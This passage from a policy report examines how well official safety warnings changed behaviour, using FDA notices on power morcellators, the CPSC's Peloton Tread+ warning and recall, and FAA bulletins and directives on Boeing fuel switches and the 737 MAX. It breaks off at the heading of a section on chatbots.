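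Other data show the same reversal. In the FDA's Sentinel system, which pools electronic health care data, morcellator use rose to 0.7–0.8 procedures per 1,000 eligible women by April 2014, then fell below 0.1. The FDA also cites *Minimally Invasive Hysterectomy and Power Morcellation Trends*, a study of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Northern California, where morcellator use fell from 11.4% to 0.02%.

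These studies had no comparison group, and newspapers had been covering the danger since December 2013, so the FDA's notice may not have caused all of the fall in morcellator use. But use had been steady or rising beforehand, so the fall can't be the continuation of an earlier decline, as it might be for pioglitazone.

The change also lasted. In 2022 The Hospitalist reported on a second study by Wright's group, covering 67,115 keyhole hysterectomies in which the surgeon left the cervix in place. Leaving the cervix makes it harder to remove the uterus whole, so surgeons had often used morcellators. They did so in 66.7% of these operations in late 2013 and in 13.3% by mid-2018.

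### Fewer keyhole operations

Surgeons who gave up the morcellator could remove the uterus through the vagina, through a slightly larger cut, or by open abdominal surgery. Professional societies feared that more women would have open surgery and be harmed as a result.

*Practice patterns and postoperative complications* (Harris, Swenson and colleagues, 2015) looked for this in the records of 18,299 Michigan hysterectomies, comparing the 15 months before the April notice with the eight months after it. *Practice patterns and complications of benign hysterectomy following the FDA statement* (Multinu, Casarin and colleagues, 2018) used national data from 603 hospitals on 75,487 patients with noncancerous conditions, 25,571 of whom had fibroids. The table compares both studies' results with those of Wright and colleagues.

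| Study and patients | Keyhole or other minimally invasive surgery | Open surgery | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harris and colleagues, all noncancerous conditions | 55.2% → 51.1% | 22.9% → 24.6% (not significant) | Major, excluding transfusions: 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Multinu and colleagues, fibroids only | 56.1% → 49.7% | 37.2% → 43.0% | Major: 1.9% → 2.4% |
| Wright and colleagues, all hysterectomies | 59.7% → 56.2% | 27.1% → 31.8% | All: 8.3% → 8.4% |

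All three groups found a move away from keyhole surgery, but they disagree about the harm. In Michigan, major complications rose across all noncancerous conditions, and readmissions within 30 days rose from 3.4% to 4.2%. However, the rise in complications was no longer statistically significant when Harris and colleagues included transfusions, and the rate of repeat operations did not change. Multinu and colleagues found no change in complications across the same broad group of patients, but they did find an increase among women with fibroids, the group in which it would be expected if the warning were the cause.

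The switch away from keyhole surgery probably did not cause all the extra complications. In Michigan, the share of keyhole surgery fell by 4.1 percentage points, while major complications rose by 0.6 points. If the switch caused the whole increase, about 15 more in every hundred of the women who switched would have had a major complication (0.6 ÷ 4.1). The equivalent figure for the national fibroid patients is about 8 in every hundred (0.5 ÷ 6.4). Both look too high, given that only about 2% of all patients had major complications. The women who switched may have been harder to operate on than most, and some surgeons may have struggled to finish keyhole operations without a morcellator, but the true harm was still probably smaller than the reported increases.

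At Kaiser, morcellation almost disappeared, yet the share of open hysterectomies fell from 11.5% to 6.9%, so the move to open surgery wasn't inevitable. Nationally, growth in keyhole surgery seems to have stalled. In the Sentinel data, its share of hysterectomies rose from 30% in 2008 to over 60% in early 2014, then levelled off. If that share would otherwise have kept growing, simple before-and-after comparisons understate how many women missed out on keyhole surgery.

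A rough calculation shows what was at stake. US surgeons perform more than 600,000 hysterectomies a year, according to *Safety Warning about Laparoscopic Power Morcellation in Hysterectomy*. At the rates Wright and colleagues found, surgeons would have used a morcellator in about 49,000 a year at the peak and about 9,000 a year by early 2015. If 1 in 350 of the women had a hidden sarcoma, surgeons were cutting up about 110 fewer sarcomas each year. Applying the increase Multinu found to the third of patients who had fibroids gives about 1,000 extra major complications a year (confidence interval roughly 150 to 1,800).

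These harms differ in severity. About 71% of women with a localised uterine sarcoma survive for five years, compared with 12% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. Siedhoff and colleagues, whose work the FDA reviews, modelled deaths from both surgery and cancer. Assuming that 0.12% of patients had leiomyosarcoma (about 1 in 830), they predicted 98 deaths per 100,000 women with keyhole surgery and morcellation, against 103 with open surgery. When they raised the assumption to 0.17% (about 1 in 590), predicted deaths were about equal, but slightly lower with open surgery.

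The dispute over the FDA's estimate therefore matters a great deal for the average patient. It matters less for older women, because the updated model strongly favoured open surgery from the age of 50 and keyhole surgery for younger women. In a separate model, Wright and colleagues found that keyhole surgery without morcellation gave better results than either open surgery or keyhole surgery with morcellation. Kaiser's surgeons seem to have moved towards keyhole surgery without morcellation.

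### Why surgeons stopped

Few surgeons said the notice itself had persuaded them to stop using morcellators. For *Impact of the 2014 Food and Drug Administration Warnings Against Power Morcellation*, Lum, Sokol and colleagues (2016) surveyed members of AAGL, a society for gynaecologists who perform keyhole surgery, and of a research network run by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. More than 70% of respondents said they had stopped using morcellators. The most common reasons for stopping or cutting back were a hospital mandate (45.6%), concern about legal consequences (16.1%) and the April notice (13.9%).

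The sample is weak. Only 8.2% of the invited AAGL members replied (615 people), compared with 60% of those invited from the research network (54 people). Surgeons angry about the warnings may have been more likely to answer, and 80.3% of respondents believed the warnings had not improved patient outcomes.

A smaller survey in Charlotte, North Carolina, had a better response rate, with 58% of 126 obstetrician-gynaecologists replying. MDedge's *Survey* (2018) reports that 45.7% gave fear of litigation as their reason for changing practice and 34.7% lack of access to a morcellator. Only 11.8% cited concern about undiagnosed cancer and 5.7% patient safety. Legal fears also seem to have spread abroad. *Contained Morcellation* cites an Italian survey in which 58.7% of gynaecologists said they would change their practice after the FDA's notice only to avoid litigation, although the FDA has no authority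 in Italy.

Despite these answers, the warning still influenced surgeons indirectly, because their hospitals were reacting to it. NEJM Journal Watch describes hospital bans as a response to the FDA's statements, and The Philadelphia Inquirer says the FDA's review led both hospitals and insurers to restrict the device. As with flutamide in Galicia, an institution turned advice into a rule. The first hospital bans, Ethicon's withdrawal and the second notice all came within eight months, so it isn't possible to say how much each step contributed.

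### Containment bags stayed rare

Surgeons who kept using the device could have cut up the tissue inside a bag placed in the body. The labels of 12 of the 25 morcellators the FDA had cleared already recommended a bag for tissue that might be cancerous. In the second study by Wright's group, bag use rose only from 5.2% in late 2013 to 15.2% by mid-2018.

There were reasons to hesitate about using containment bags. The FDA allowed the first containment system for morcellators onto the market only in April 2016, and it required the manufacturer to warn that the system had not been clinically proven to reduce the spread of cancer. Complications were also more common with a bag (4.5%) than without one (3.3%). The FDA did not advise surgeons to use morcellators only with a containment system until 2020, after the period covered by the study's data. The FDA's *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators* repeats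 that advice and warns against using morcellators on women over 50 with fibroids.

Surgeons did not become noticeably better at avoiding hidden cancers either. Of the patients morcellated before the warning, 0.17% turned out to have uterine cancer, compared with 0.12% of those morcellated afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. But because surgeons used the device so much less, the number of women whose cancers they cut up fell from 54 to 7 between two periods of equal length. They used a bag in only one of those seven operations.

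### How typical the response was

Most FDA warnings have achieved much less. Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed studies of the agency's drug warnings published between 1990 and 2010. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none.

Even the apparent successes may be overstated. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* summarizes later reviews as showing that studies that allow for existing trends tend to find smaller or mixed effects. The 6% average reduction in the international study of drug advisories is consistent with this. The morcellator studies were mostly simple before-and-after comparisons, but a better method would be unlikely to reduce an 80% fall to anywhere near 6%.

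Clear instructions may be part of the explanation. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compared warnings issued in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia in Scotland. The evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning. The researchers linked this to differences in how regulators designed and distributed the two warnings, and noted earlier evidence that warnings work better when they specify what prescribers should do. The FDA's morcellator notices named one device and one use to avoid.

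The kind of product probably mattered as well. Hospitals buy and store morcellators, so one manager can stop every surgeon there from using them. Surgeons also had other ways to do the same operation. A drug warning usually has to change the habits of thousands of doctors who can still prescribe the drug, and some of their patients may have no good alternative.

A large response to a warning can also deprive people of a treatment they need. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary of Dusetzina's review, describes modest falls in the use of drugs among patients who were not at risk. Similarly, the morcellator warning was about fibroids but also changed hysterectomy for other noncancerous conditions.

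The drug varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is a more worrying example. The FDA warned about possible psychiatric side effects, and the health service for US military veterans added safety measures. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that prescribing then fell in that service, and that use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers could not separate the FDA's influence from that of the veterans' service, but they concluded that the fall in prescribing may have harmed public health.

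## Consumer products: the 2021 warning on Peloton treadmills

Nobody can stop people from using a treadmill at home the way hospital managers could stop their surgeons from using power morcellators. On 17 April 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) urged people with children at home to stop using the Tread+, a treadmill made by the exercise company Peloton. The CPSC published the warning without Peloton's agreement. Peloton publicly rejected the warning, but agreed to a recall 18 days after it was published. There is less evidence on how owners responded, and it is less encouraging.

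### Two years of reports, then a death

Peloton sold about 125,000 Tread+ machines in the United States between September 2018 and April 2021, for about $4,295 each. The moving belt could pull a child, a pet or a ball under the back of the machine.

CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the text of a later settlement, sets out the agency's charges. Peloton began receiving reports of such incidents, some involving injuries, in December 2018. It started moving a warning label to the rear of the machine and looked into adding a guard there, but it did not tell the CPSC. On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died after being trapped under a Tread+, and it reported the hazard the next day. The report lacked contact details for some customers, so the CPSC had to subpoena that information. Peloton (2021) said those customers had asked it not to volunteer their details.

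The CPSC issued its warning 44 days after Peloton's report. The warning, reprinted in CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021), cited 39 incidents, including the death. It advised anyone who had to keep using the treadmill to lock the room while using it, then unplug it and hide the safety key. The CPSC believed at least one incident had happened while a parent was running, so locking the machine between workouts would not remove the danger.

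Peloton replied the same day that there was "no reason to stop using the Tread+" as long as owners followed the instructions, including those to keep children away and remove the key after use. It added that the machine met all applicable safety standards and that the company had offered to make a joint announcement. Peloton's shares fell 10% the next trading day, according to *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up* (Wahba, 2021).

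On 5 May the two sides jointly announced a recall (CPSC, 2021). Peloton stopped selling the Tread+ and offered full refunds. Its chief executive, John Foley, apologised in the announcement and said the company had made a mistake in its first response to the agency's request for a recall.

The warning probably sped up the recall, which came 18 days later, but that gap overstates how fast the warning worked. The CPSC had asked for a recall before it went public, and its acting chairman described "weeks of intense negotiation". Evidence also grew between the warning and the recall, with the number of incidents in the CPSC's notices rising from 39 to 72. Peloton also knew that the agency could start a formal case if the talks failed. Consumer Reports' *Peloton Recall* (2021) called the recall the right move but argued that the delays showed product safety law needed an overhaul.

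In January 2023, CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) announced a settlement of $19,065,000, about 3.5% of what 125,000 machines would have brought in at list price. About $16 million was for reporting the hazard late, and the other $3,040,000 was for delivering 38 machines after the recall, or $80,000 per machine. None of the penalty was for ignoring the warning. Peloton did not admit breaking the law.

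### What the law allows the CPSC to say

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that makes, distributes or sells a product must report to the CPSC immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product either has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard" or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company therefore has to report before it is sure that anything is wrong. According to the U.S. Code, whether a hazard is substantial depends partly on the number of products sold, the pattern of the defect and the severity of the risk.

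Section 6(b) of the Act (*Public disclosure of information* in the U.S. Code) limits what the CPSC can then tell the public about a product if people could readily work out who made it. The CPSC must normally send the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days before publication and allow the manufacturer to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the Act's purposes.

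If the manufacturer disputes a document's accuracy and the CPSC still wants to release it, the agency must give at least five days' further notice. During that time, the manufacturer can ask a federal court to block the release. If the CPSC requests a fast ruling, the court must rule within 30 days. A manufacturer that used every step could delay the release by about seven weeks, even if it lost.

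The rule is stricter for information that the company itself reported. The CPSC can publish this information only if it has started a formal case over the product, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety require faster disclosure. Such a finding also lets the agency shorten the 15-day notice, which is how it issued the Tread+ warning.

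A manufacturer can also insist that the CPSC print its comments. The Tread+ notice therefore included both the CPSC's warning that the machine posed serious risks to children and Peloton's claim that it was "safe for Members to use in their homes". If a notice turns out to be inaccurate or misleading, the CPSC must publish a retraction in an equivalent way. ACUS recommended a similar rule for all agencies in 1973.

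In most recalls, the company and the CPSC agree on a repair, replacement or refund and announce it together. These recalls are legally "voluntary", but once the CPSC has announced one, nobody may sell or distribute the product. Peloton's 38 deliveries after the recall announcement broke this rule. A warning alone does not make it unlawful to sell the product.

If the company refuses, the CPSC can seek a mandatory recall. It issues a complaint, and the company is entitled to a hearing before the agency can order it to notify buyers or offer a remedy. The company can then challenge the order in court. The CPSC can also go straight to a federal court over an "imminently hazardous" product, but the legal test is hard to meet.

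### Does section 6(b) delay warnings?

Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants Congress to repeal section 6(b). Gregg (2019) makes the group's case in *Delay and Secrecy*. The most persuasive example is the Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper made by Fisher-Price. In May 2018 the CPSC knew babies had died in "inclined sleep products", but it warned parents about them without naming any, and few parents would have recognised the term. Consumer Reports later identified the Rock 'n Play only because CPSC staff accidentally sent it unredacted data, which linked the product to at least 19 deaths. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the sleeper the day before the magazine published its findings in April 2019, and Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of them within a week.

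Gregg's other main example, IKEA's Malm dressers, is weaker. The CPSC had warned about falling furniture since 2009 but did not name the Malm until 2015, after two children had died. But parents need to anchor dressers of every brand to the wall, so a general warning made sense, as Gregg partly concedes.

Section 6(b) also creates a lot of paperwork. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1980, it has covered documents requested under freedom of information law. In 2014 the CPSC sent manufacturers 6,639 notices of planned disclosures, mostly by post. It wrote again in 203 cases to tell companies it had rejected their claims of inaccuracy.

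The main argument for section 6(b) is that it encourages companies to report early. Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a law firm's defence of the provision, notes that many reports turn out not to involve a hazard. Companies might not report their suspicions if the CPSC could publish them immediately, and a false alarm could ruin a small firm. LexBlog's *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information* (2019) responds to a common comparison with the US road safety regulator, which has no such restriction. Carmakers have to notify that regulator only once they have identified a safety defect, so it doesn't receive the same early, uncertain reports.

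Mintz also denies that companies have a veto, and legally this is correct. The CPSC decides, and a company that objects has to persuade a court. Courts have mostly sided with the agency in the cases Gregg describes. In one, a judge found that a press release about dolls had violated section 6(b), but refused to order a retraction because the release was not inaccurate or misleading. Gregg replies that disputes still take time, and that a small agency avoids them by publishing vague warnings.

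The Peloton case gives each side some support. The CPSC was able to name the product against the company's wishes despite section 6(b), but the promise of confidentiality did not get Peloton to report early. By the CPSC's account, Peloton received its first reports more than two years before it contacted the agency. That delay was far longer than the 44 days the CPSC then took, and repealing section 6(b) would not have shortened it.

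### A contested recall can take years

In July 2021, two months after the Peloton recall, the CPSC filed a complaint against Amazon over more than 400,000 items that other companies had sold through Amazon's warehouses, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. Amazon argued that it only handled logistics for these sellers and was not legally a distributor. The CPSC did not issue its final order until January 2025, and Amazon challenged it in court two months later.

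The comparison makes the formal route look a little worse than it was, because Amazon had already stopped selling the items and contacted buyers. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether Amazon was legally responsible and whether it had to do more. Still, an agency that can expect years of litigation has a strong reason to try publicity first, as the FDA did when it had no power to order food recalls.

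### What owners did

A recall can end sales in a day, but it removes products from homes only if owners respond. CPSC staff told a 2017 workshop that consumers had returned or repaired only about 6% of the recalled products they owned. The remaining danger is probably smaller than that figure implies, since many people throw cheap products away without reporting it. A full refund on a $4,295 treadmill should have drawn a better response, but it is unclear how many Tread+ owners accepted it.

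Incident reports give some indication. The table shows the CPSC's published counts, which do not agree with each other.

| Date of count | Reports of people, pets or objects pulled under | Injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March 2021, according to the 2023 charges | More than 150, including the death | 13 |
| 17 April 2021, in the warning | 39, including the death | No total given |
| 5 May 2021, in the recall notice | 72, in addition to the death | 29, all to children |
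| 18 May 2023 | 351, in addition to the death | 90 |

CPSC's *Peloton Tread+ Rear Guard Repair Approved* (2023) counted 279 additional reports in the two years after the recall, including 61 injuries. Some of these incidents may have happened before the recall. When Peloton wrote to owners in March 2021, some reported earlier incidents, and the recall may have had the same effect. If the charges are right that Peloton already had more than 150 reports in March, the recall notice left out about 80 of them, and these may have been added to the count later. That would still leave about 200 reports, so many people probably kept running on the machine.

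The terms of the recall made this easier. Owners who did not want a refund could have Peloton move the treadmill to a room that children couldn't enter. Peloton also added software that locked the machine after each use until someone entered a passcode. The lock would not help a child who came up behind a parent mid-run, the situation the CPSC had described in its warning. The CPSC did not approve a physical fix until May 2023. This was a rear guard that cuts the power when it touches something, and Peloton planned to deliver it that autumn. Peloton had already extended the full-refund period by a year, as the CPSC's *Peloton Extends Full Refund for Consumers with the Recalled Tread+ Treadmill* (2022) announced.

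### Warnings to sellers who do not answer

In 2021 the CPSC rarely issued a warning without the company's agreement. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counted 38 warnings in 2023 and 63 in 2024 about products whose makers had refused a recall. The 2024 total was higher than that of the previous nine years combined, so the CPSC issued fewer than 25 such warnings in total from 2015 through 2022.

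The number of warnings almost certainly rose again in 2025. The CPSC reported 542 recalls and warnings that year, and Product Safety Letter (2026), a trade publication, reported 422 recalls. That suggests about 120 warnings, nearly twice the 2024 figure. This estimate is rough because the sources seem to count differently. The CPSC called its total a 32% increase, which implies about 410 recalls and warnings in 2024, but Public Interest Network counted 368.

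The main reason for the increase is that more of the sellers are abroad. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* explains that the agency cannot force foreign manufacturers and sellers to act, and that many of them, especially in China, ignore its messages. CPSC (2025) said that Chinese products made up just under half of its recalls and warnings in 2024 and nearly 66% in 2025. In one week of May 2025, the agency issued 28 recalls and warnings, nearly all for Chinese products. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Record Breaking Week of Enforcement Actions Against Chinese Manufacturers* reports that many were unilateral.

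The CPSC's later increase in warnings did not require a change in the law. Peter Feldman, then a CPSC commissioner, had argued in *CPSC Proves Once Again that Section 6(b) is not a Gag Rule* (2023) that the agency could have issued more warnings all along. The increase supports his view, but it does not show that the warnings work.

Peloton had a valuable brand, a share price and US showrooms to protect, and the CPSC could fine it. An overseas seller with a made-up brand name has little to lose from a warning and can relist the product under another name. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a cordless drill that the CPSC warned could explode. Amazon removed it after the warning in October 2024, but six months later a nearly identical drill with the same branding was still on sale on Temu, a Chinese online marketplace.

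With such sellers, the marketplace is often the only party that can remove the danger quickly. Yet *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that only a small fraction of warnings and recalls in the year to April 2026 concerned listings on Chinese platforms. Buyers also lose out when a warning replaces a recall, because nobody offers them a refund or repair. The consumer group PIRG made this criticism in March 2026, according to Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026).

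The government has begun trying stronger measures. In July 2026 it asked a federal court to block imports and sales of Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which had allegedly started hundreds of fires in homes. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes the legal provision behind the request as rarely used. A court order can stop goods at the border and bind sellers in the United States, even if the manufacturer never replies.

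### Who decides on a warning now

The CPSC's leadership has changed greatly since the Peloton case. President Trump fired its three Democratic commissioners in 2025. A judge reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July. Product Safety Letter reported that by late August Feldman had become acting chairman, with sole power to take steps that usually need a majority of commissioners. For about a year, a single official could apparently make the health and safety finding needed for a unilateral warning.

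Two more commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, took office in August and September 2026, and CPSC (2026) still described Feldman as acting chairman in late October. The agency has asked for a smaller budget of $135 million for fiscal 2027, with no cut to its 459 staff. In August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers told the CPSC that it should have a set procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a unilateral warning.

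## Aviation: advisory bulletins and mandatory directives

US aviation already has something like the set procedure that manufacturers want the CPSC to adopt. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides that a problem with a type of aircraft is an "unsafe condition", it issues an airworthiness directive, which operators must obey. Otherwise it can issue an information bulletin, which they may ignore. In late 2018 the FAA used both instruments within six weeks of each other, and neither worked as intended. Air India skipped the inspections in the bulletin because they were optional. The directive, which concerned the Boeing 737 MAX, was mandatory but left the aircraft dangerous.

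### How the FAA chooses

Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002), the FAA can issue a directive only if it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A mechanic's mistake on a single aircraft would normally not meet the second requirement.

The regulation does not define "unsafe condition", so FAA engineers rely heavily on their own judgment to identify one. For airliners, they estimate how many accidents a fault would cause if nobody corrected it.

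An operator that ignores a directive breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft. An operator can propose a different way to address the danger, but an FAA manager must approve it before it is used. FAA directives apply to aircraft under US jurisdiction, and regulators in other countries normally adopt them for aircraft designed in the United States.

The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin* (2013), an order to the agency's staff, sets the rules for bulletins. Staff can use a bulletin for a concern they have not found to be unsafe. They must state in the bulletin that the concern is not an unsafe condition, but they don't have to explain why.

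The order also bars staff from using a bulletin as a stopgap while they prepare a directive. This is unusual, since governments often start with advice. In an emergency the FAA can instead issue a directive without the usual public consultation, and the directive binds operators as soon as they receive it.

An FAA bulletin about an airliner comes with an official assurance that the problem falls short of the legal threshold for a directive. The FDA's morcellator notices and the CPSC's treadmill warning included no such assurance. In aviation, home-built aircraft are the exception. They have no approved design for a directive to correct, so the FAA issues only a bulletin even when it knows the aircraft is unsafe.

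### The fuel-switch bulletin

Pilots use fuel control switches to start and cut off the flow of fuel to each engine. A lock prevents accidents by making the pilot lift the switch before moving it. In 2018 Boeing told the FAA that some airlines had found switches on their 737s with the lock disengaged, which meant that someone could knock a switch out of position and shut down an engine in flight.

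The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin NM-18-33* (17 December 2018) covered eight families of aircraft, including the 787, because Boeing had used a similar switch design on all of them. The FAA recommended that operators try to move each switch without lifting it while the aircraft was on the ground, and replace any switch that moved. For some 737s, it also recommended a new switch with a better lock.

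The FAA asked operators to do this "at the earliest opportunity" but gave no date. It labeled the text "This is information only. Recommendations aren't mandatory." The agency said that, based on the limited data it had, the concern was not an unsafe condition.

It also asked operators to report any failed locks to Boeing. The FAA needed inspections to find out how common the fault was, but its provisional view that the fault was not unsafe gave airlines a reason not to inspect. A lack of reports could then mean either that the locks were sound or that few people had checked them.

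### Why Air India did not inspect

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. In a preliminary report published a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found that both fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position within moments of take-off, which starved the engines of fuel.

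Fortune (2025) reported that Air India told investigators it had not carried out the inspections because they were "advisory and not mandatory". The airline had complied with every airworthiness directive that applied to the aircraft.

The airline's explanation is unusually direct evidence that an organisation ignored advice because it was only advice. Most studies of alerts infer people's reasons from their actions or rely on surveys with low response rates. But this is only one airline's explanation, given after a disaster, and the advisory label may not have been its only reason for not acting. The FAA had also told the airline that the condition was not unsafe, and the reports of faulty locks had come from operators of a different model.

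Air India had also followed all the alert service bulletins for the aircraft, which are urgent notices from the manufacturer. In the United States, these become binding if the FAA writes them into a directive. If some of the bulletins Air India followed were only advisory, it did not ignore all optional notices, and the FAA's reassurance may have mattered as much as the advisory label.

### The cause of the crash is still unknown

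None of this shows that the switches caused the crash. The investigators established that the switches moved, but not why. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not.

There are also reasons to doubt that the missed inspection made any difference. Air India had replaced the aircraft's throttle control module, which contains the switches, in 2019 and again in 2023, according to the preliminary report as quoted by NDTV. An inspection in early 2019 would probably have checked switches that were no longer on the aircraft when it crashed. The Quint notes that the module was replaced for reasons unrelated to the switches. Nobody had reported a defect in the switches since 2023, according to STAT Times, and the AAIB made no safety recommendations for the 787 or its engines at that stage.

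In February 2026, an Air India pilot reported a possible defect in a fuel switch on a different 787 after a flight from London to Bengaluru. Boeing found nothing wrong with the switch's lock but was still inspecting the rest of the module in July, according to *Boeing finds no fault with Dreamliner fuel switch after Air India report* (Senjo, 2026).

On the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB repeated that it had never meant the preliminary report to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). The father of the flight's captain has asked India's Supreme Court for a separate, independent investigation. On 18 November 2026 the government told the court that the AAIB's investigation was in its final stage, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026).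 No final report had appeared by early December.

### India makes the inspection compulsory

After the preliminary report, the FAA stood by its 2018 judgment that a disengaged lock on some aircraft did not make the fuel switches themselves unsafe, AirlineGeeks reported in *After Crash Report, FAA Declares Boeing Fuel Switches Safe*. Petersen (2025) reports in *Which Airlines are Ordering Fuel Switch Checks and Why?* that the FAA and Boeing also privately told regulators and airlines that no further action was necessary.

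India's aviation regulator went further on 14 July 2025, ordering airlines to complete the inspections in the FAA's bulletin by 21 July. South Korea also asked its airlines to check their switches, Deccan Herald reported. On 22 July, Air India announced that it had inspected every 787 and 737 in its own and its subsidiary's fleets and found no problems with the locks, according to AP News' *Air India says no issues in locking mechanism of fuel control switches* (2025).

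Air India completed in about ten days an inspection it had left undone for six and a half years. The order doesn't fully explain this, because the airline said it had started on 12 July, two days before the regulator acted. Airlines in other countries also began checks that nobody had ordered. The crash and the publicity around the preliminary report were probably enough to start many inspections. The order then required Indian airlines to finish theirs by a deadline.

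The speed of the work suggests that difficulty had not kept Air India from doing the inspection earlier. The inspection needed no new part unless a lock failed, and the airline could do it while the aircraft was on the ground. A deadline in the original bulletin, or a requirement to report whether the inspection had taken place, might have been enough to get it done, even without a full directive.

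The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin 2025-09* (2025), issued that September, concerned wire on switch guards in the 787 that might stop pilots from releasing passengers' oxygen masks or deploying an emergency power source. The FAA told operators, in the same words as in 2018, that the recommendations were not mandatory.

### The first 737 MAX directive

Almost six weeks before the fuel-switch bulletin, the FAA had issued a binding rule to address a much more serious danger. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

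The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could counter this with switches on their controls, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

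The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash, and gave airlines three days to add a warning and a procedure to the flight manual. If the stabiliser kept pushing the nose down, pilots were to counter it with the electric controls, switch off the stabiliser's motor, and then move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit.

Even this modest change required a directive, at least in part because the FAA does not let its staff use bulletins to change the limitations section of a flight manual. But the directive did not mention MCAS by name, and it did not change the software or the software's dependence on one sensor. The FAA called the directive an interim measure while Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

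### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

On 3 December 2018 FAA engineers completed a risk assessment of the MAX. They estimated that, without a fix, MCAS would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft, or roughly one every three years. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public at a hearing a year later.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected the new procedure to control the risk until the software was ready. Critics on the committee thought the estimate should have led to a grounding. The agency and its critics agreed that MCAS needed fixing but disagreed about how much risk to accept for a few months.

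The engineers' estimate of 15 crashes was alarming, but it was probably still too low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAXs in early 2019, so the fleet would have flown at most about 135 aircraft-years in the four months after the directive. At that rate, the chance of a crash in those months was less than 2%, even if the new procedure did no good. The single crash in that time could have been bad luck, but more likely the engineers had underestimated the danger.

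### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given a false reading, and MCAS had again pushed the nose down.

Ethiopian Airlines said it had briefed its pilots on the directive. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the new procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS forced the nose down again.

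Investigators disagree about how far the crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew had let the aircraft fly too fast and had not used the electric controls enough before switching off the motor. If the board is right, pilots who carried out the procedure perfectly might have saved the aircraft. They would still have had to recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds while several alarms were sounding, and the directive had not made that emergency less likely.

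Uptake alone does not show how much a bulletin or directive reduced a hazard. The MAX directive reached its audience within days and put a procedure in the manual, but a faulty sensor could still set off MCAS. Air India did not act on the fuel-switch bulletin when it was issued, but found no faulty locks when it finally checked its fleet, so the delay may have done little harm.

The FAA could remove the danger before the software was ready by grounding the aircraft. CISA's binding directives have a similar fallback, which is to take an unpatched machine off the network. Grounding an airliner costs far more than disconnecting a server, which helps explain why the FAA was slower to use its fallback.

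### How the grounding came about

Other governments grounded the MAX before the United States did. China ordered its airlines to ground it on 11 March, the day after the second crash. That same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. The European Union grounded it on 12 March, while the FAA maintained that it had seen no evidence to justify doing the same.

Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon. It said newly refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site had changed its assessment.

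China and the FAA required different amounts of proof. China acted because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed in similar circumstances within five months. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause. Waiting for that evidence protects airlines from a costly mistake but leaves passengers at risk during the investigation. The FAA had reason to need less new evidence than usual, because its engineers had already estimated in December that the same fault would cause more crashes.

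The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. When the FAA lifted it in November 2020, it issued another directive with the same legal force as the one from 2018. This time airlines had to install software that compared the readings from two sensors and prevented MCAS from pushing the nose down repeatedly. They also had to reroute some of the stabiliser's wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service.

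## Chatbots and vulnerable users: warning letters from US attorneys general

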